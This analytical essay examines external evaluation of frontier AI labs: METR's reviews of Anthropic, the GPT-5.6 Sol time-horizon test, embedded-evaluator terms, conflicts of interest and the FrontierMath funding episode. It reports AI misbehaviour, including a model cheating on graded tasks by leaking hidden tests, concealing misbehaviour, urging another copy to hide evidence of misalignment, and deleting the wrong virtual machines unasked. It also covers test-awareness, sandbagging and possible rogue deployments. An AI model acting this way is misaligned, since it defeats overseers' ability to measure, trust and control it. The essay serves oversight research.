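METR's strongest criticism so far came in May. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its employees, but METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly accelerate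 research, and add to the danger, well before it automated research completely.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A reader who checked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the main finding, which concerns the report itself.

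METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, and recommended the original to readers. In 2025 it had published only the final version, so readers could see how many problems the earlier one contained but not what they all were. Publishing both versions lets a developer fix its mistakes without removing the record of them. Even so, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that Anthropic's argument depended heavily on evidence the public couldn't see. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with the company, but did not assess whether Anthropic had good reason to leave it out.

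In the same period, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of that summer, its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident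 that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For this review, METR had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter its conclusions.

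### The embedded team

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. On 15 October the company announced that it had started doing so with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and workspace. According to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

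Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, because some of the information is commercially valuable or could help people do harm. Anthropic therefore lets outsiders see the information and report their reasoned conclusions. It accepts that evaluators need independence and says they should not own shares in the developer. It compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

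Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. No outside body has set minimum terms, so Anthropic and METR had to settle both questions between themselves.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR published its most detailed assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

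METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It accepted no payment, only free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. It saw the scores of unreleased models but did not try the models itself, and had not asked to.

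Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated the acceleration as

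(points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before then).

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, sets METR's estimates beside what Anthropic had written in its own risk report in August.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it) |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
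| Index, alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Index, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's public August report | Less than 2 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 therefore better shows how uncertain the result is. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, dividing by that baseline also makes the later progress look more impressive.

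METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing it with them could understate its progress.

Access to unreleased models changed the results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding the recent internal models raised an earlier estimate, from one of Anthropic's own publications, from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. The extra models also strengthened the evidence that the trend had really changed. With only the public models, an outsider could reasonably have attributed the improvement to a single unusually good model.

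METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Researchers said they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described early signs that this might change.

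### Comparing Anthropic's public and private statements

Brinsa also compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR had also read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

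The public statement may still have been accurate. METR's estimate was for October, after several more months of progress, and it covered all causes of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, but that matters when a company tells the public how close it is to a danger it has warned about. As with the FDA and the antidepressant trials, only someone who had seen both versions could point out the difference.

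Anthropic had published much larger numbers for other measures. It had said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that AI coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, although some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. Anthropic had also said it took seriously an estimate that one of its models made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely. In informal polls in October, the average answer from Anthropic staff was that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

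These figures can all be higher than two without contradicting METR's estimate. For example, if a research project is half coding and half waiting for a model to train, and AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the original time. That makes it only about 1.8 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Alongside the assessment, METR reviewed what Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) said about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing her own investigation, went further. She concluded, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that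 Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR can judge whether Anthropic has reached such a threshold, but Anthropic decides where to set it, and the *Risk Report* includes a change to the threshold for automated AI research.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the start that METR freely shared its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in how efficiently a model learns), important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks that could slow further progress.

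Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The company's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic had sped up its research could help rivals do the same and worsen the problem METR was studying. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and it alone decided what to remove. In 2025 METR had publicly judged the company's redactions reasonable. This time it reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

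METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't. Readers know that the public case is incomplete and roughly where the gaps are, so they can give the conclusion less weight or ask that someone else see the missing evidence. If METR hadn't had this right, Anthropic could have removed the same material and the report would have looked complete.

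Readers can't tell from disclosure whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, though. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but thinks they should be able to see enough evidence to form their own views on difficult scientific questions. They could then also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. The November assessment fell well short of this standard on the evidence that mattered most.

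The redactions don't seem to have hidden a conclusion more or less reassuring than the one METR published. METR published its central estimate, which was higher than the figure Anthropic had given the public. In terms of the first section's calculation, Anthropic left r, the chance that the public learns of a finding, high for the conclusion but reduced the public's ability to check it. Many people will have seen only the conclusion anyway, since AP (2026) summarized it in one sentence as the work of "an independent monitoring group".

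Anthropic also controlled part of the scope. Partway through the project, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But METR could not insist on finishing the check, so it lacked full managerial independence in the National Research Council's terms.

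### The case against METR

The writer SE Gyges, the most forceful critic of the relationship, answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) with "No." The essay came out in September, after Amodei had promised to embed evaluators but before Anthropic announced METR's terms.

Gyges argues that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a research centre it shares with some of those employees. Gyges praises METR for admitting this but thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require it to withdraw. The November assessment later disclosed that one member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

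The essay also questions METR's financial independence. Free tokens are worth money, even if METR would never sell them. Gyges points to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organization that METR grew out of. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

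Another objection concerns METR's size. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands of people, and doubts that METR could even record everything Anthropic does. Gyges also thinks that only a tiny fraction of METR's staff work directly on evaluating models. METR lists 27 technical staff, which suggests that the fraction is larger, though these staff study several companies and also do other research.

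Finally, Gyges rejects the comparison between METR and a bank examiner. A bank examiner works for the government, which can punish the bank, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. But Anthropic invited METR in and can end the arrangement. Gyges expects METR's staff to know this and to avoid upsetting the company.

### Which objections METR's record answers

METR's 2026 reviews were much harsher than would be expected if social ties or fear of losing access had made it reluctant to criticize Anthropic. In May METR rejected Anthropic's evidence, and in October it doubted that Anthropic's methods could detect a higher risk. In November it published an estimate of acceleration above Anthropic's public figure and complained about the redactions. It also warned readers that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic gave METR more access after the May review, so harsh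 criticism has not yet led to the punishment that Gyges expected.

There is less evidence of how METR would behave if the stakes were higher, because it has not yet had to tell Anthropic publicly that a model was too dangerous to use. In all five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed that the risk in question was low or very low. Even a strict evaluator would have agreed if the risk really was low, so the agreement doesn't show whether METR is strict or lenient. Its criticisms were mostly about Anthropic's reasoning and gave the company little reason to delay a model. METR came closest to a disagreement with practical consequences when it suggested that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold.

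Openness could do more to address the worry about social ties. Readers who can see the evidence can check whether friendship has softened the conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they would need to do this for the November assessment. A public body, or a second evaluator with the same access and no ties to METR, could check it for them. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the full report.

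Disagreements can't make up for a small staff either. METR's findings show that a few people can find important problems when they choose the right questions, as the people who checked the Shuttle's software did. But those checkers had years of experience with the system, while METR spent only about half a person-year on its most detailed study of Anthropic. METR's new funding should let it hire more people, and the embedded team will have longer to learn how Anthropic works.

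The objection about authority still mostly holds. Anthropic can no longer veto a finished report, which is a real improvement, but it still decides whether METR may stay, which requests for information to grant and what to redact. METR said earlier that it did not provide meaningful oversight, which is closer to Gyges's view than to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners. NASA's checkers can't stop a launch, but they report to managers who can, and the project they are examining can't remove them. METR reports to the public, which has no direct power over Anthropic, and the published terms don't require the company to act on METR's findings.

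## OpenAI's outside testing and the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

METR also evaluates OpenAI's models. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, shortly before release. The model cheated on so many tasks that METR could not measure how capable it was. METR could report this openly because it was independent, but its independence did not help it solve the problem.

### What METR received, and what OpenAI could block

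According to METR, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably with fewer restrictions), the model's raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up Codex for outside evaluators. It also shared some benchmark scores and incidents from internal use, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at how AI companies use and monitor their own models.

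METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. OpenAI therefore had the most control over findings based on non-public information, which other outsiders were least able to check.

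### How a time horizon works

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, and recorded how consistently it finished each one. METR then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

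P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. P is one half when t equals h, so h is the time horizon.

When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, small changes in its success rate have a large effect on the estimated horizon. If β is 1, a model that completes half of the 10-hour tasks has a horizon of 10 hours. At 90% the horizon is 90 hours, and at 95% it is 190 hours. That five-point increase more than doubles the estimate, which is by then far longer than any task in the test. How the evaluator scores a few long tasks can therefore determine the result.

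### Three estimates from the same test

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

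| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it may cheat on tasks it could have done honestly. Counting them as successes treats stealing the answer as equal to working it out. Leaving them out avoids both problems but left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

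If the model had not cheated, each of those attempts would have either succeeded or failed. An honest run should therefore give an estimate between the first and last figures, apart from chance variation, but these differ by a factor of more than 20. For GPT-5.4, the same decision changed the estimate by a factor of only about two.

METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It could have published only the first, 11.3 hours, which would have looked unremarkable. Transformer notes that this is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Because the figure came from METR's usual method, an evaluator eager to please OpenAI could have justified publishing it alone.

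OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's own safety report on the model, also says the result wasn't robust. But its summary leaves out all three figures and METR's warning about oversight. It adds OpenAI's view that the cheating may come from training the model to follow instructions and be persistent. Readers can follow a link to METR's post and compare the two, which they couldn't have done if METR had reported only to OpenAI.

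### What METR concluded without a measurement

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is reasonable, but it is weaker than an independent test because OpenAI supplied the scores, and the argument from the trend assumes that the model is not a sudden jump in capability, which is one of the things a capability test is supposed to check.

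METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had told METR about it. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour, such as systematic power-seeking. It credited OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of the model and for not training against the chain of thought.

The weakness of this argument is that it generalizes from misbehaviour that was easy to see. A monitor that catches many clumsy attempts may still miss careful ones, and nobody knows how many it missed. One of the incidents involved an attempt to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR partly acknowledged the problem, saying it might become more worried if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought a conventional test before release could not settle the question,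 since an evaluator would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

### When the model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness can distort a result even if the model never cheats. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, which looks for this awareness in the chain of thought, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. In two other tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found some awareness in 3.2% of samples in one and 9% in the other.

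The drop from 43% to 16% could mean that the model recognized fewer tests, or that it recognized just as many but mentioned it less often. The chain of thought can't show which explanation is right.

In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Evaluation awareness could still have affected the results, since a model that thinks it is being graded on honesty may also behave more cautiously in other ways. Apollo found that the model was equally accurate with or without an incentive to answer wrongly, which is some evidence that it wasn't hiding its abilities.

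The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from an earlier experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on o3, reported in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). The researchers edited o3's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation between awareness and good behaviour. But o3 is an older model, and newer ones may react more or less strongly.

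### Why a second evaluator may see the same thing

An OpenAI employee running the original o3 test would have seen the same misleadingly low rate as Apollo, because who employs the tester does not affect how the model responds to the test.

This reduces the benefit of using two evaluators, which the first section calculated by assuming that their failures were unrelated. Suppose both evaluators use a test that a dangerous model recognizes half the time, and that the model behaves perfectly when it recognizes the test. Otherwise, each evaluator has an independent 80% chance of catching it, so each catches 40% of dangerous models. If their failures were unrelated, the two together would catch 64%. But both fail whenever the model recognizes the test, so they catch only 48%, and adding more evaluators could not raise this above 50%.

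Different tests can help if the model finds some of them harder to recognize as tests. OpenAI tried to make one of its own tests realistic by having GPT-5.6 Sol continue real records of the company's internal coding work from the middle. It then showed the model a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

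In this test, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, in about 1 case in 400 by Transformer's reading of the results. OpenAI had seen a similar increase when the model was used inside the company. In one incident, a user authorized it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). It couldn't find them, so it ran the deletion on three others without asking. Outside evaluators would need access to OpenAI's records to build a test like this, so OpenAI's own staff had an advantage that independence could not replace.

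### Apollo's case for looking inside the model

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have white-box access so that they can look for signs that a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. It points to Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% when it examined the model's internal activity. Anthropic later used a method that turns internal activity into written descriptions and found such signs 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned a test.

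Anthropic has also suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour then increased. Apollo argues that if a developer uses a technique like this, outside evaluators should be able to use it too. More generally, it wants them to have the same access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. It also asks for the raw chain of thought, the ability to retrain the model, and versions with fewer safeguards.

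METR had the raw chain of thought and a less restricted model for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its list of what OpenAI provided doesn't mention the model's internal activity. Apollo evaluates models itself and would benefit from the access it is asking for, but the o3 experiment supports its argument, because nobody could have done it by only sending inputs and reading outputs. But the methods for reading internal activity are still new, and their results also need interpretation. Suppressing a pattern might make the model less aware of the test but also change it in other ways. Apollo believes that isolated testing environments could protect the developer's secrets, but leaves the technical details for researchers to work out.

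### How OpenAI's terms have changed

The sample contracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 defined confidential information broadly, including the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement. One contract lifted the restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempted research publications based on publicly available models. Evaluators therefore needed OpenAI's permission to warn others about a model before its release, when a warning would have been most useful.

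In May 2026, OpenAI published guidance on what a good evaluation report should contain. It recommended that evaluators explain which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. METR included much of this in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol a month later. But the guidance did not change who approved publication or specify how outsiders should test for misalignment.

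In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the principles give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions.

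OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as a pilot. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay makes sense when a report would show attackers an unfixed weakness, but the public also learns of the problem later.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
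|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
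| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful work. METR had also recently reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the two organizations have provisionally agreed on another review.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. The disclosure terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts and similar to those METR has at Anthropic.

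Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious concern might therefore decide to say nothing.

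Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment but uses computing power and equipment that OpenAI provides. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant the lab's requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but can't publish those results. In the first section's terms, r is zero for the public for that model, however serious the finding. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee directly. Transluce can therefore bypass the people it is examining, as NASA's software checkers can, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

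Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability (the study of how models work internally), has the assignment closest to what Apollo recommends. It is also the evaluator whose work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its findings will do less to help outsiders judge them.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he considers it a retreat from Altman's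 promise.

### Whether more access would be enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access doesn't by itself make an evaluation useful. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example. METR could read the model's reasoning and test a less restricted version, which helped it recognize that its measurement had failed, but it still had no reliable estimate of the model's time horizon.

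In the first section's terms, more access is useful when it raises s, the chance that the evaluation detects a danger, or shows that s was lower than people thought. If s is zero, a clean result provides no reassurance, however many internal documents the evaluator has read.

Evaluators don't yet know s for the most serious risks. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. She therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature.

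OpenAI's September principles address part of this problem. Constantin explains that they define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions, assumptions and limits stated. That gives an evaluator something definite to disprove. But one claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove it, whereas finding none would mean little unless Apollo knew how often its search catches real attempts. Apollo could estimate this by planting known examples in the records and counting how many the search caught, much as the researchers in Gujarat checked the auditors with repeat readings. Even then, the planted examples might be easier to find than a real attempt by a model trying to hide it.

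## Who pays AI evaluators

METR and Transluce accept no payment from OpenAI for examining its models. Anthropic, by contrast, announced on 18 September 2026 that it would directly pay the consulting firm Accenture for evaluators embedded inside Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither existed yet.

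### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its staff will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Accenture had agreed to buy Faculty for about $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal*. Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, whereas METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The $1 billion is what each company expects to spend, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

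With that much money, Accenture could assign far more people to Anthropic than METR can, and METR's small staff was one of Gyges's main objections. But Accenture and Anthropic also do a lot of other business together. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two were forming a joint business group and would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. TechInformed reported that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would also get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is now the tool's largest user.

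Accenture is Anthropic's customer and sales partner as well as its evaluator. It earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt its own sales. The risk of losing those sales may matter more than the evaluation fee. Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be 0.3% of the total.

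Accenture also has reasons to be strict. Its clients would suffer if it recommended a model that misbehaved, and it could offer them a different model instead. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also lets Accenture profit from a rival's success.

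Financial auditing has had a similar problem. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but no such rule applies to AI evaluators.

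*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter the AI Evaluator Forum published on the same day as the Accenture announcement, says that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with developers. Accenture has such business. The letter also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The forum's members have their own interest in these rules. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and a ban on other business would exclude a large competitor. But the rule against Andersen's kind of consulting, which was not written by an AI nonprofit, rests on the same reasoning.

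Anthropic said in September that it was still working out many details of embedded evaluation, and in October that evaluators should not depend financially on the developer. Accenture as a whole easily meets that standard, but the Faculty team assigned to Anthropic may depend heavily on the company. A fee fixed for several years, which Anthropic could not cut in response to a finding, would give the team some protection. Publication rights would also help by letting readers check whether the business ties had softened a report. But Anthropic gives Accenture narrower publication rights than it gives METR, which has no comparable business with the company.

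### The FrontierMath episode

Undisclosed payments do more damage than disclosed ones, as Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, found in early 2025. In November 2024, it had published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, mostly secret mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models could solve fewer than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support.

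In January 2025, an anonymous user of the forum LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that many of the mathematicians hadn't known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, while other developers did not. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six contributors had told her they hadn't known about this exclusive access, and that most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had.

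Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch had told some, but not all, contributors that an AI company was paying, and had not named the company. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch was also preparing about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

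A promise not to train on the problems covers only the most obvious misuse. A developer that has the solutions can still try several versions of a model, or several ways of running it, and announce the best score. That score will be higher than the model would achieve on new problems of the same difficulty.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and got a score of about 10%. There are several innocent explanations for the gap:

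- OpenAI's December score came from settings that let the model use a great deal of computing power, and its chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch's.
- OpenAI may have used better software to run the model.
- An OpenAI employee said that the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use, so it was not quite the same model.
- OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

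The different problem sets can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 had been among the original 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on those. Differences in the model or in how OpenAI ran it must account for much of the rest, and neither would imply cheating. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but the secrecy about the funding made many people less willing to accept an innocent explanation.

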